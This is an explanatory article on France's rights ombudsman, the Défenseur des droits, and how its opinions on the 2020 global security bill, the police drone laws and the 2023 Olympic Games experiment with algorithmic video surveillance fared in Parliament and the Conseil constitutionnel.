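# The Défenseur des droits on algorithmic video surveillance and French security laws

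## The Défenseur des droits, its opinions to Parliament, and how to tell whether they were followed

The Défenseur des droits is France's independent rights ombudsman. Anyone can complain to it, free of charge, about a public service, discrimination, the treatment of a child or the conduct of a police officer. The name also refers to the person who heads the institution. Claire Hédon held the post from July 2020, and François-Noël Buffet has held it since 23 July 2026 (Défenseur des droits, 2026). The institution also gives Parliament non-binding written opinions (*avis*) on bills. Since 2020 it has used them to comment on police drones, body cameras and software that analyses camera images.

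### The mandate

Article 71-1 of the Constitution, added in 2008, requires the Défenseur to see that public administrations respect rights and freedoms. The President of the Republic appoints the Défenseur for a single six-year term, after Parliament has given its view, and cannot revoke the appointment. An organic law of 29 March 2011 sets out the detailed rules. (Organic laws supplement the Constitution, and the constitutional court must review them before they take effect.) The 2011 law merged four older bodies: a mediator for disputes with the administration, a children's ombudsman, an anti-discrimination authority and a commission on the ethics of the security forces. Article 4 of the final text, the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi organique relatif au Défenseur des droits* (2011), accordingly listed four missions. Parliament added a fifth in 2016 and strengthened it in 2022, according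 to an Assemblée nationale hearing record.

The Défenseur des droits has five areas of responsibility: the rights of people dealing with public services, the rights of children, the fight against discrimination, the ethics of the security forces, and the protection of whistleblowers. Hédon listed all five to the deputies on the law committee in June 2025 (Défenseur des droits, *Audition devant la Commission des lois de l’Assemblée nationale*, 2025).

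Surveillance is not on that list, and data protection belongs to another authority. The institution reaches surveillance bills mainly through its work on security ethics and discrimination. The organic law makes it responsible for the conduct of everyone who carries out security activities in France, including municipal police and private guards as well as the national police and the gendarmerie. These people wear body cameras, fly drones and watch the screens. They are also filmed themselves, and the institution's investigators use footage of police operations as evidence. Surveillance can lead to discrimination because software may make more mistakes about some groups of people than others, or the authorities may use it more heavily in some districts. *Algorithmes : prévenir l'automatisation des discriminations*, which the institution published in May 2020, covers the general problem. Hédon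 opened her opinion on the global security bill that November by citing both missions. The opinion drew above all on almost twenty years of investigations into complaints against the security forces, including those by the commission that the institution had replaced (Défenseur des droits, 2020).

### How an opinion comes about, and what force it has

Under article 32 of the organic law, the Défenseur may recommend any change in the law that seems useful, without being asked. The Prime Minister may consult the institution on a government bill, and the Prime Minister or the president of either chamber may consult it on any question in its field. It then has one month to reply. Deputies and senators also regularly invited Hédon to hearings on bills, and most of these hearings led to a published opinion, according to the Défenseur des droits' review of her term, *Pour que le droit n’oublie personne*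 (2026). The Défenseur cannot delegate this power to a deputy ombudsman, so every opinion commits the Défenseur personally.

An opinion is not binding, and it is weaker than the recommendations the Défenseur makes on individual complaints. Under article 25, the authority concerned must respond to a recommendation by a set date. If it does nothing, the Défenseur can order it to act and, if it refuses, publish a special report on the refusal. Article 32, which covers opinions, contains no such steps, and no minister or member of Parliament has to answer or even acknowledge an opinion.

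In 2020, two deputies tried to find out how often legislators follow the institution's opinions. Their *Rapport d'information sur le Défenseur des droits* (Dubost and Morel-À-L'Huissier, 2020) gives figures from the institution's directors for other kinds of recommendation. Between 2011 and 2015, the addressees fully followed 34 of 39 general recommendations and 29 of 36 individual ones. For requests to discipline police officers and other security staff, the directors gave a rate that had "stabilised at 0%". There was no consolidated rate for recommended changes to the law, although the directors said that a count was under way. The deputies nonetheless deplored how little the public authorities took the institution's opinions into account.

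The number of opinions is much better documented. Dubost and Morel-À-L'Huissier counted 120 between 2015 and mid-2020, 14 of them in 2019. The Défenseur des droits issued 61 in the six years of Hédon's term, about half as many over a slightly longer period, alongside more than 90 parliamentary hearings. It issued 7 in 2024 and, according to its *Rapport annuel d’activité 2025* (2026), 9 in 2025.

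Anne Levade, a law professor who wrote to the two deputies, saw reason for optimism because consultation is optional, so the authorities presumably ask only when they mean to consider the answer. That may hold for requested opinions, but Hédon gave hers on the global security bill unasked, to legislators who had shown no sign of wanting it. Ten days later, the national human rights commission (CNCDH) complained in its *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurité globale* (2020) that nobody had consulted it, the Défenseur or the data protection authority.

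In December 2020, the *Proposition de loi organique portant renforcement des missions et de l'indépendance*, by the deputies Morel-À-L'Huissier, Dubost and colleagues, would have made consultation compulsory by replacing "may be" consulted with "is". It would also have extended the duty to members' bills on a chamber's agenda. Parliament amended the organic law in 2022 to deal with whistleblowers but left article 32 unchanged, as the marked-up text accompanying the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2022-838 DC* (2022) shows.

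### The other bodies that examine a bill

At least four other institutions may comment or rule on the same bill, and only the last in this table can force a change.

| Body | Its part in a bill | When the law requires its involvement | Does its view bind Parliament? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Défenseur des droits | Opinion on rights within its five missions | Never | No |
| CNIL, the data protection authority | Opinion on the use of personal data | Government bills dealing with personal data | No |
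| CNCDH, the national consultative human rights commission | Opinion on human rights in general | Never | No |
| Conseil d'État, legal adviser to the government and highest administrative court | Legal opinion before the bill reaches Parliament | Government bills | No |
| Conseil constitutionnel, the constitutional court | Review of the voted law before promulgation | Organic laws; ordinary laws only if someone refers them | Yes |

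The work of the Défenseur and the CNIL overlaps. Under the *Loi no 2011-334 du 29 mars 2011 relative au Défenseur des droits* (Journal officiel, 2011), the Défenseur or a representative sits on the CNIL and can speak but not vote. The CNIL told Dubost and Morel-À-L'Huissier that people seeking access to data held by an administration can sometimes turn to either body. On a bill about cameras, the two will often object to the same clause, the CNIL on data protection grounds and the Défenseur on grounds of privacy or police ethics.

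The Défenseur des droits cannot refer an ordinary law to the Conseil constitutionnel. That power belongs to the President, the Prime Minister, the president of either chamber, 60 deputies or 60 senators. The Spanish and Romanian ombudsmen can refer laws to their own courts, and the committee that first proposed the French institution wanted to give it the same power. The Défenseur can, however, send the judges written observations, as it did on the immigration bill in January 2024, according to its *Rapport annuel d’activité 2024* (2025).

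### From bill to law

A bill goes first to a committee of the Assemblée nationale or the Senate, which amends it, and then to the full chamber, which normally debates the committee's version. The other chamber repeats the process. If the two texts still differ after two readings in each chamber, or after one under the accelerated procedure, seven deputies and seven senators meet in a joint committee (*commission mixte paritaire*) to negotiate a common version. Both chambers must then approve it. If no common version is adopted, the government can ask the Assemblée to make the final decision. The Conseil constitutionnel may then review the law before the President promulgates it. The Défenseur's own organic law had two readings in each chamber, a joint committee and a final vote on 15 March 2011. The Prime Minister referred it the same day to the Conseil constitutionnel, which ruled on it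 in *Décision no 2011-626 DC du 29 mars 2011* (2011).

A government bill (*projet de loi*) must come with an impact study and an opinion from the Conseil d'État. A member's bill (*proposition de loi*) needs neither, though the president of a chamber may ask the Conseil d'État for an opinion, and it gave one on the member's bill behind the 2022 whistleblower reform. Deputies of the majority tabled the global security bill, and the government backed it. The CNCDH complained that the government had obtained its policy without the legal advice or the debate on impact that a bill of its own would have required.

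The Défenseur's influence is easier to trace on a member's bill, because it may be among the first public bodies to raise a legal problem. On a government bill, the Conseil d'État and the CNIL have usually given their opinions before the text is public, so the version the Défenseur reads may already contain the safeguards they asked for.

### Algorithmic video surveillance

Algorithmic video surveillance (*vidéosurveillance algorithmique*, VSA) is software that analyses camera images automatically and alerts an operator when it detects a listed event. An ordinary camera system only transmits and records, so somebody has to watch the screens or search the recordings afterwards, and no control room can watch hundreds of streams at once. VSA uses the same cameras, but a trained model picks out people, vehicles and objects in successive frames, and the system follows their positions. A rule defines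 the event, such as a bag that has not moved for some minutes with nobody near it, or a crowd denser than a chosen level. When the images match the rule, the operator receives an alert, looks at the scene and decides what to do.

Facial recognition turns a face into a numerical template and compares it with stored templates to establish who the person is. The template is biometric data, meaning data on physical or behavioural traits, processed by technical means that make it possible to identify someone. VSA, as the term is used here, flags events without naming anyone. The distinction is not always clear, because software that follows one person from camera to camera by clothing or gait singles out an individual without needing a face or a name.

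### Tracing an opinion

Checking whether Parliament followed an opinion starts with dividing the opinion into separate points, some of which are firmer than others. In November 2020 Hédon found the safeguards in some provisions plainly insufficient, while about others she only asked whether they served a legitimate aim. A request to delete an article is easier to check against the final law than an expression of doubt. If the opinion doesn't mention an article, that does not necessarily mean Hédon approved of it, because she warned that she had too little time to cover all 32.

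A reader then has to trace each point through the bill as tabled, the version each chamber adopted, the joint committee's text and the promulgated law. A change that a committee made before the opinion appeared cannot be due to it. One chamber may also adopt a requested change that the joint committee later removes, and comparing only the original bill with the final law would miss this.

A change to a bill that matches the opinion does not prove that the opinion caused it. The best evidence is an adopted amendment whose explanatory statement cites the Défenseur. Committee reports and debate transcripts can also establish the link. A rejected amendment that cites the opinion shows that members used it, even though they lost the vote. If nobody cites the opinion, it may still have had influence, but there is no proof that it did.

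The institution's directors would probably find this test too strict. They told Dubost and Morel-À-L'Huissier that recommendations need time to "infuse" before anyone acts on them. This is a fair reason to look at later laws as well as the one under debate. But the longer the delay, the more other causes could explain the change.

When Parliament follows the Défenseur des droits' advice, the most common alternative explanation is that another body influenced it. When Hédon objected in 2020 to wider access to body-camera recordings, she relied on an opinion the CNIL had given in 2016. Had Parliament kept the existing safeguard, both institutions could have claimed credit, and only the record of the debates could have shown which one had influenced the decision. The same difficulty arises outside surveillance. In the review of Hédon's term, the institution lists the January 2024 ban on placing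 minors in immigration detention among the advances that its exchanges with ministers made possible, and adds that the ban brought France into line with the position of a United Nations committee. The institution had repeatedly called for the ban, but it was clearly not the only body to do so.

Changes made by the Conseil constitutionnel need to be considered separately from those made by Parliament. The judges may strike out a provision, or uphold it on condition that the authorities read it in a certain way (a *réserve d'interprétation*). They answer the complaints in the referral and may raise others themselves. If a clause the Défenseur criticised reaches them intact, Parliament did not follow the opinion, whatever the judges decide. If they share the objection, that alone does not show that they took it from the Défenseur. According to the review of Hédon's term, her warnings contributed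 in 2021 to the "withdrawal" of the global security law's article 24, on images of police officers. "Withdrawal" suggests that the legislators removed the article themselves, which can be checked against the successive texts and the court's decision.

Article numbers can also mislead. An opinion uses the numbering of the bill as it stood at the time, which changes as members add and delete articles. The experiment with VSA was article 7 of the Olympic Games bill and is article 10 of the law of May 2023. A reader who looks up article 7 of that law to see what became of the Défenseur's criticisms will find something else, and may wrongly conclude that Parliament dropped the experiment. It is safer to follow the wording of the clause from one version to the next.

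## The 2020 opinions on the global security bill and what became of each criticism

Two deputies of the governing majority, Alice Thourot and Jean-Michel Fauvergue, tabled the global security bill on 20 October 2020. They argued that insecurity was taking increasingly varied forms, from rudeness on public transport to fights between gangs, and that national police, municipal police and private guards should work more closely. A version from January 2020 had kept to that theme. The October version added provisions on drones, wider use of body cameras and new protection for officers, according to the CNCDH's *Avis sur la proposition de loi relative à la sécurité globale* (2020). On 26 October the government chose the accelerated procedure, with a single reading in each chamber.

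Hédon issued opinion 20-05 on 3 November, two weeks after the bill appeared, and opinion 20-06 on 17 November, a week before the Assemblée nationale voted. The CNCDH backed both opinions. It described the second as completing the first, and cited the second for the Défenseur's fears about drones. This section follows the opinion of 3 November through Parliament because it contains the article-by-article legal reasoning.

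### Street cameras

Hédon wrote that under existing law, only individually authorised members of the national police and gendarmerie could view images from street cameras. Article 20 extended this access to municipal police and to City of Paris staff with police duties. She relied on the case law of the Conseil constitutionnel, which had restated in 2012 that anyone who collects, consults or passes on personal data must have a reason of general interest and act in proportion to it. The sponsors had given no reason for the wider access, so there was nothing to weigh the intrusion against. She concluded that the article could infringe privacy disproportionately.

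Parliament kept the extension, which became article 40 of the final law. Municipal officers may now receive images from shopkeepers' cameras that film the street outside, and from other public authorities' systems, but only as needed for their work. A government decree must set their training in data protection and ensure that the system records who views which images.

The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2021-817 DC du 20 mai 2021* (2021) gave the reason that Hédon had found missing. The judges held that municipal police exist to keep public order and that preventing breaches of it is a constitutional objective. They upheld the article on the condition that officers see only images from the territory of their own municipality or group of municipalities. The court's territorial limit made the result narrower than the clause Hédon read.

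### Body cameras

When Parliament first regulated body cameras in 2016, it banned officers from viewing their own recordings. Article 21 removed that ban. It also allowed live transmission to the command post and to colleagues involved in the operation, and added a new purpose for the cameras, "informing the public about the circumstances of the intervention".

The Défenseur des droits objected to all three changes. Hédon said that removing an essential safeguard was liable to infringe privacy, and that the sponsors should clarify what live transmission was for. She said that using the recordings to inform the public would turn a surveillance tool into a means of communication. She doubted that this counted as a purpose of general interest, and pointed out that it would harm the people visible in the recordings.

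The case for the first two changes is clearer in article 45 of the final text than in the original bill. Officers may transmit images live only when their safety, or that of other people or property, is threatened. They may view their own recordings only when necessary to find an offender, prevent an imminent breach of public order, help someone or state the facts accurately in a report.

Opposition members who referred the law to the court objected to that last ground. They complained that an officer who could check the footage would have an advantage over the person filmed, even in later proceedings. The judges replied that the criminal courts would decide how much weight to give such a recording as evidence, and they upheld the article. Parliament had required tamper-proof recordings and a log of consultations made during an operation, but the court extended both requirements to every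 consultation until the recording is erased.

The prohibition Hédon wanted to keep is gone, but live transmission has the defined purpose she asked for. The third change, which would have made informing the public a purpose of body-camera recordings, was dropped. In May 2021 the court listed their purposes as preventing incidents, gathering evidence of offences and training officers.

Of all the criticisms in the opinion, this one matches the final law most closely, but there is little evidence that Hédon caused the change. *Amendement n° CL336* (2020), by Molac and Acquaviva, two deputies outside the majority, had already proposed that any release of footage should respect the privacy of the people filmed, that publicity should be as restricted as possible, and that its purpose should be explicit. The amendment is dated 31 October, three days before the opinion, and the committee adopted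 it. At least two legislators had therefore seen the problem independently of her.

### Drones

In May 2020 the Conseil d'État stopped the police from using drones to check compliance with the rules for leaving lockdown, in a case brought by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and the human rights association Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH). It found a serious and manifestly illegal breach of privacy as the law then stood. Article 22 of the bill was meant to give police drone surveillance a legal basis, and it listed ten purposes, from preventing terrorism to regulating traffic.

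Hédon considered drone surveillance very extensive and particularly intrusive. The permitted uses were very broad and included demonstrations, where drones could be used to identify large numbers of people and collect their personal data indiscriminately. The bill protected the inside of homes, but she found its privacy safeguards in no way sufficient. She did not say what safeguards would have been.

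Other bodies reached similar conclusions. The Conseil d'État had advised the government on drones in October, before Hédon's opinion, but its advice became public only on 13 November. The Conseil warned of the effects on rights and asked for a prior study of the risks. The CNCDH opposed general use of drones outright. It noted that people can read how to request images on a sign beneath a fixed camera, but that it is hard to see how the police could give them this information for a drone. In January 2021 the CNIL, consulted by the Senate's law committee, advised a trial before any permanent authorisation. Parliament limited the trial to municipal police and gave the national forces permanent powers.

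By the final vote on 15 April 2021 the clause had become article 47. It required an authorisation from a magistrate or prefect (the state's representative in each département), justified by the circumstances of each operation. The court struck down the powers of both the national forces and the municipal police all the same. It accepted that Parliament may authorise drones to keep order and investigate crime. But because they can film a very large number of people, follow them over a wide area and go unnoticed, it demanded "particular safeguards", and it found four weaknesses:

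- The purposes were too broad. Investigators could use a drone for any offence, however minor, and municipal police could use one to enforce any order a mayor had issued.
- Parliament had set no maximum duration for the national forces' authorisations, and no limit on the area under surveillance.
- In most cases the police did not have to show that other means of filming would be difficult or dangerous.
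- Nothing capped the number of drones in the air at once.

According to the court's later *Commentaire, Décision n° 2021-834 DC du 20 janvier 2022* (2022), the scheme was unconstitutional because of its accumulated weaknesses rather than any single one. Like Hédon, the judges worried about the number of people filmed and the breadth of the permitted uses. They did not share her particular concern about demonstrations. Public gatherings were one of the few cases where article 47 already required the police to show that other means would not be enough.

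Laurent Fabius, then president of the court, said in an interview published by the Conseil constitutionnel that the ruling in no way affected the state's capacity to prevent disorder. Events bore him out. The government brought the drones back in a bill on criminal responsibility and internal security, which Parliament adopted on 16 December 2021. Article 15 dealt with drones for keeping order and article 16 with drones in criminal investigations. Parliament had plainly drafted article 15 with the 2021 ruling in mind:

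| Weakness the court found in 2021 | Article 15 of the second law | Court's decision of January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes too broad | Six purposes for police and gendarmerie, plus smuggling for customs; gatherings only if serious disorder is likely | Accepted |
| No limit on duration or area | Three months, renewable, or the length of the gathering; only the area strictly necessary | Accepted, but the prefect may renew only if drones remain the only means of achieving the purpose |
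| Other means not always considered first | The request must justify the need for drones | The prefect must first check that less intrusive means are unavailable or would seriously endanger officers |
| No cap on numbers | A maximum in each authorisation, and another for each département | Accepted |

The new law also banned sound recording, facial recognition on board the drones and automatic links to other databases. The judges added that the police could not get round the ban by running facial recognition on the images elsewhere. Other kinds of automated analysis became an issue with the Olympic Games law. The judges struck out a clause that would have let the police fly drones for up to four hours in an emergency after only informing the prefect. They also struck out the municipal police's drone powers for the second time, partly because these covered any sporting or cultural event, even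 if no one expected serious trouble.

While the bill was still before Parliament, the Observatoire des Libertés et du Numérique, a coalition of digital rights groups, argued in its *Analyse de constitutionnalité des articles 7 à 9* (2021) that the new text still lacked most of the safeguards missing from article 47 and offered even fewer than that article. Based on the table, this criticism seems too harsh for the law Parliament adopted, although the judges had to add the last-resort rule. A decree published on 20 April 2023 set the rules for using the drones, according to Vie publique's *Usage de drones par les forces de l'ordre* (2023).

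The safeguards Hédon found insufficient in 2020 are now much stronger, but the police may still fly drones over demonstrations. There is little sign that she directly influenced the second law. When the government presented the bill to the Assemblée nationale's law committee, it said it had taken account of the parliamentary debates, the court's 2021 ruling and the Conseil d'État's advice, but did not mention the Défenseur.

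### Filming the police

Articles 20 to 22 gave the police more images of the public, while article 24 restricted the publication of images of officers. It set a penalty of a year in prison and a €45,000 fine for anyone who published the face of an officer on duty, or any other identifying detail except the service number, with the aim of harming the officer's "physical or psychological integrity".

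The sponsors wanted to protect officers from threats, an aim the CNCDH accepted. They could also point out that the offence required an intention to harm and did not stop anyone from giving images to investigators. The government later added that the offence applied "without prejudice to the right to inform" and that the harmful aim had to be "manifest".

Hédon thought the wording far too vague for a criminal offence, which the law must define clearly. She also thought the offence unnecessary. Police officers must in principle be identifiable, and a 2008 interior ministry circular had confirmed that they cannot object to being filmed at work in public places. Where anonymity is justified, as for counter-terrorism officers and intervention units, the law already protects it.

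Her most distinctive argument was that her institution's investigators use videos that appear online, often when the people who filmed them have not gone to any authority. In two decisions she cited, the institution had used footage from journalists and private individuals to identify officers and establish what they had done. The exception for giving images to investigators did not guarantee that they would still get such footage, because a video that nobody dares to publish may never reach them. Investigators could not count on the press either, since journalists can refuse to hand over material and *Le Monde*'s internal charter forbids handing it over.

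She repeated the point on 25 November, the day after the Assemblée adopted the bill, at a hearing on the policing of demonstrations before a committee chaired by Fauvergue, the bill's co-sponsor. The Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Mme Claire Hédon, Défenseure des droits* (2020) records her warning that the bill as it stood would make her work even harder because of a lack of images. She described a video of a recent arrest in which an officer kept hitting a demonstrator who was already on the ground. Even with the video, her staff had trouble identifying the officer.

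Large marches took place on 28 November, days after a video showed police officers beating a music producer, Michel Zecler, in his Paris studio. On 30 November the leaders of the majority's groups in the Assemblée announced that they would rewrite article 24 completely. The Senate then replaced it with a different offence, which the joint committee kept as article 52. The new offence punished "provocation" to identify an officer on an operation when the manifest aim was to cause harm, and it no longer mentioned publishing images. The maximum penalty rose to five years in prison and a €75,000 fine.

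The Prime Minister asked the court to examine article 52 but raised no objection to it. The judges struck out the offence because Parliament had not defined it clearly enough. They could not tell whether it covered only provocation during an operation or also the later identification of officers who had taken part in one, or whether prosecutors had to prove the harmful aim separately from the provocation.

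This is the principle Hédon had invoked, and the second defect concerns the phrase she had attacked. But the judges did not examine the complaints about freedom of expression. The decision contains no statement that people may film the police, or need to, although LDH welcomed it as reaffirming both in *Censure de la loi « Sécurité globale »* (2021). Parliament rewrote article 24 and the court struck out the new version, so the institution's own account that the article was "withdrawn" is also inaccurate.

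### The outcome, criticism by criticism

Hédon also objected to two articles that have little to do with surveillance. Article 10 required foreign applicants to have held a residence permit for five years before working as private security guards, which she thought risked discriminating by nationality. Article 23 removed automatic sentence reductions for certain offences against police officers, elected officials and others. She opposed it because it applied rules designed for terrorism to offences that varied widely in seriousness.

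| Criticism (article of the bill) | Final text (article of the law) | Court's ruling, May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal police access to street-camera images (20) | Kept, with training and a log of access (40) | Upheld, for images from the officers' own territory |
| Live transmission from body cameras (21) | Kept, only where safety is under threat (45) | Upheld |
| Officers' access to their own footage (21) | Kept, on four grounds (45) | Upheld, with secure recordings and a full log until erasure |
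| "Informing the public" as a purpose (21) | Dropped | Nothing to rule on |
| Drones (22) | Kept, with prior authorisation (47) | Struck down; returned in 2022 with stronger safeguards |
| Publishing images that identify police (24) | Replaced by an offence of provocation to identify (52) | New offence struck down |
| Five-year permit rule for foreign guards (10) | Kept for people from outside the EU (23) | Upheld |
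| No automatic sentence reductions (23) | Kept; threats no longer covered, but more groups of victims (50) | Upheld |

Parliament dropped one of the eight measures and replaced another with a harsher offence. It kept the other six but narrowed several. The bill's supporters suffered their two most prominent defeats, on drones and on images of the police, in court.

### Whose influence?

Hédon's influence is easiest to find among the bill's other critics. The CNCDH expressly associated itself with her two opinions and cited the first when discussing sentence reductions. The UN human rights experts who wrote to the French authorities on 12 November may also have borrowed from her. Their letter, quoted in LDH's *Loi « Sécurité globale »* (2020), described "the publication of images and recordings relating to police interventions" as essential to the right to information and legitimate in a democracy.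 Hédon had called such publication legitimate nine days earlier, in almost identical French. The wording may have reached the experts through LDH, which had asked the UN to intervene.

The deputies' referral to the court also appears to borrow from Hédon's opinion. They challenged the permit rule for foreign guards by citing the UN covenant on civil and political rights, convention 111 of the International Labour Organization, articles 8 and 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights and several EU directives. Hédon had cited the same texts, along with the covenant on economic and social rights. The court rejected these arguments, replying that it does not test laws against treaties and that the directives were irrelevant because the permit rule was not meant to implement them.

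Street protest seems to have influenced Parliament on article 24 more than Hédon's opinion did. The Assemblée adopted the article three weeks after the opinion of 3 November, but two days after the marches, the majority promised to rewrite it. Hourdeaux (2021), in *«Sécurité globale»*, also describes a vast mobilisation, which the government hoped to calm with a new "article 18" in its parallel bill on republican principles. Hédon's opinion may have given the protesters arguments, but so did the UN letter and the CNCDH.

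The Défenseur's influence on the Senate is harder to judge. On 15 December, the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner wrote to the Senate's law committee about the bill. The letter mentions the Défenseur (Conseil de l'Europe, 2020), so senators at least had a reminder of her position while they were working on the text. François-Noël Buffet, who now holds her post, chaired the committee at the time.

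Besides the two opposition referrals, the judges received a submission from Amnesty International France (2021) on drones and images of the police, and a joint one from unions and campaign groups, Syndicat de la Magistrature et al.'s *Contribution extérieure sur la loi pour une sécurité globale préservant les libertés* (2021). LDH credited the outcome to the protest coalition and to the referral, which it said deputies, academics and lawyers had written together. The court's reasoning does not mention the Défenseur. On drones, the Conseil d'État had raised the privacy problem twice before Hédon wrote about the bill, so the judges could easily have reached the same result without her.

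## The opinion on the 2023 Olympic Games law and its experiment with algorithmic video surveillance

The drone law of January 2022 banned facial recognition on board but did not settle whether the police could run other software over camera images. The rules on fixed cameras did not settle this either. Vuilletet, Bellamy and colleagues (2023), in *Rapport sur le projet de loi relatif aux jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques*, describe a legal vacuum in which the railway company SNCF had run about twenty trials since 2017 under the CNIL's supervision. In July 2022 the CNIL considered that the absence of a ban did not amount to permission. Like the Conseil d'État a few months earlier, it suggested that Parliament legislate.

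The government's bill for the 2024 Paris Games set up an experiment with VSA in article 7, now article 10 of the law. The Games were only part of the reason for the bill. The Sénat's *L'essentiel sur le projet de loi relatif aux jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques* (2023) reports that most of the bill's 19 articles were permanent and that the government presented only eight as specific to the event.

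### How the experiment works

The software may analyse images from fixed public cameras and drones. The footage must come from an event venue and its surroundings, public transport vehicles and stations, or the roads that serve them.

Only sporting, recreational and cultural events qualify, and only if their attendance or circumstances put them at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. The rule can therefore cover a large concert as well as an Olympic final, but it excludes political demonstrations and events where the only risk is to property.

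The law left the list of things the software may look for to a government decree, issued after an opinion from the CNIL. The decree of 28 August 2023 lists eight:

- abandoned objects
- the presence or use of weapons
- a person or vehicle going against the normal direction of traffic
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- crowd movements
- excessive crowd density
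- fires

The state may develop the software itself or buy it. If the software learns from examples, the training data must be relevant and representative, and the developers must choose them so as to identify and prevent bias and errors. The software must log events automatically, and its operators must be able to stop it at any time. The state must test it in realistic conditions and certify that it complies before anyone uses it.

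The prefect, or in Paris the prefect of police, authorises each use in a reasoned decision that names the event, the area and the duration. The authorisation lasts a month at most, though the prefect may renew it while the conditions are still met. Anyone affected can challenge it in the administrative courts, which can suspend it in urgent proceedings.

An alert may only point out one of the listed events. It goes to the police, the gendarmerie, the fire service, municipal police or the security staff of SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP, who decide how to respond. No prosecution or decision about an individual may be based on the alert alone. The law also bans facial recognition, biometric identification, the use of biometric data and any automated link to other databases of personal data.

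### What the Défenseur asked for

This account of Hédon's position relies on passages quoted by Martin, Abomangoli and colleagues (2023) in *Amendement n° 620*, which deputies of the left-wing party La France insoumise tabled on 16 March 2023. The amendment gives no number, date or title for the document it quotes, which may have been a formal opinion or something less formal, such as a letter. The Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2023* (2024) counts eight opinions that year, including one to the European Parliament. Its chronology includes opinions on squatting, employment and immigration, but none on the Games.

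In the quoted passages, Hédon cited her institution's duty to fight discrimination and its earlier work on the risk of discrimination by algorithms. She therefore asked that the Défenseur be involved in the follow-up to the experiment and receive the evaluation report alongside the CNIL and Parliament.

These requests are modest compared with Hédon's criticisms of the global security bill. They concern her institution's own role, and in the quoted passages she does not ask Parliament to drop or narrow the experiment. Martin and her colleagues wrote that they "firmly" opposed the experiment, and called the Défenseur's involvement a lesser evil. A reader of the amendment could easily mistake their opposition for Hédon's.

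### Discrimination without facial recognition

The study Hédon cited was the May 2020 report on algorithms, which her institution had published with the CNIL. It traced discrimination by algorithms largely to data. A system makes more mistakes about groups that are under-represented in its training data, and data from past decisions can pass on the prejudices behind those decisions. A system can also disadvantage one group by combining criteria that look neutral.

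A second report, *Technologies biométriques : l'impératif respect des droits fondamentaux*, followed in July 2021. It covered software that assesses people from their features or behaviour as well as software that identifies them. It called for an explicit ban on applying facial recognition to images from existing surveillance cameras, including body cameras.

Both kinds of data problem can occur even when the software does not identify anyone. If a developer trains a model to detect falls or unusual movements using footage in which nearly everyone walks without difficulty, someone with an uneven gait may set off more false alerts than other people. Peytavie, Regol and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *Amendement n° 720* about disabled people, whose movements may differ from what the algorithm treats as normal.

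More representative footage would help with that problem, but not with the one Vannier, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Amendement n° 538*. They feared that the software would pick out behaviour common among people who live outdoors, particularly the homeless, and so reinforce existing discrimination. This could happen even if the software made no mistakes, because the unfairness comes from the decision to treat a certain behaviour as suspicious when some people have nowhere else to do it.

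Human checking is only a partial remedy. An operator can dismiss a false alert, but the software has already selected which people the operator looks at, and nobody checks the scenes it does not flag.

The decree, published five months after the debate, addresses some of these concerns. In its July 2022 position, the CNIL had mentioned far more worrying uses, such as detecting people who stay somewhere unusually long, or facial expressions and behaviour that suggest distress. The decree's list of eight events includes none of these, and no general category of "abnormal behaviour". Most of the list concerns objects, crowds and fires. The entry on falls is more problematic, because if the cameras did not capture the fall, the software may have trouble telling an injured person from someone sleeping on the pavement.

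### Does analysing behaviour count as biometric processing?

If the software did process biometric data, the experiment would breach its own ban on doing so, and the state would have to meet a much stricter test of necessity under data protection law. Both sides accepted that gait and gestures are behavioural characteristics. They disagreed about the rest of the definition of biometric data, which covers such characteristics only when they allow or confirm a person's "unique identification".

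The government responded in the bill itself, which excluded biometric data. The rapporteur, Guillaume Vuilletet, likewise argued in his report that "augmented" cameras do not rely on the biometric data that facial recognition needs. On this reading, a system that reports a person in a forbidden area detects an event without identifying anyone.

La Quadrature du Net (2023) sent members of Parliament a long note that went through each test for biometric data, ending with unique identification, and called for a ban. Opponents argued that software can uniquely identify people without learning their names. To follow someone walking the wrong way, it has to distinguish that person's body from everyone else's, and the police can then approach that person. In an open letter published by the free-expression group Article 19 (2023), 38 organisations warned that France would become the first EU country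 to explicitly legalise such surveillance.

The opponents' reading stretches the definition of biometric data, though they are right that anonymity in this sense offers little protection to someone standing in front of a police officer. Picking out one figure for a few seconds doesn't necessarily produce data that could confirm who the person is later, or on another camera. Following someone across several cameras by gait or clothing comes much closer to doing so. Whether the system uses biometric data therefore depends on how each function works, and a clause declaring that it uses none cannot settle the question.

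### What Parliament added

The Conseil d'État and the CNIL had examined the bill before Parliament received it. The Revue Politique et Parlementaire quotes the CNIL as calling the experiment a turning point that would help define the role of these technologies in society. In its opinion of 8 December 2022, the CNIL nonetheless recognised that the bill contained the main safeguards it had recommended in July, including limits in time and place, the exclusion of biometric data, a ban on links to other files and the absence of automatic decisions.

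Parliament then added others. The last column shows whether an earlier request appears in the committee report or in the CNIL's July 2022 position, as the report describes it.

| Safeguard | Who added it | Earlier request |
|---|---|---|
| Use only if proportionate to the aim | Senate committee, on the rapporteur Agnès Canayer's proposal | CNIL |
| General information campaign by the interior ministry | Senate committee (Canayer) | CNIL, in general terms |
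| Human control and management of the risk of bias | Senate committee (Canayer) | None mentioned |
| Training for everyone with access to alerts | Senate committee (Canayer) | None mentioned |
| Data protection law to cover training images | Senate committee (Durain) | None mentioned |
| Declarations of interests from outside suppliers | Senate, full chamber (Durain) | None mentioned |
| Public to be informed in advance | Assemblée committee (Acquaviva) | None mentioned |
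| Evaluation report to be published online | Assemblée committee (Belluco) | None mentioned |

"None mentioned" is weak evidence that an amendment was original, because Vuilletet and colleagues rarely say where amendments came from. They do for the end date. The government first planned to end the experiment on 31 December 2024, then moved the date to 30 June 2025 on the advice of the Conseil d'État. The Assemblée's committee restored the December date, partly to avoid anticipating a decision to make the system permanent. The final law sets the end date at 31 March 2025, halfway between the two dates.

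The Conseil d'État proposed adding "and containing various other provisions" to the bill's title because much of the bill was permanent. The bill that reached the Senate did not have these words in its title, but the final law does.

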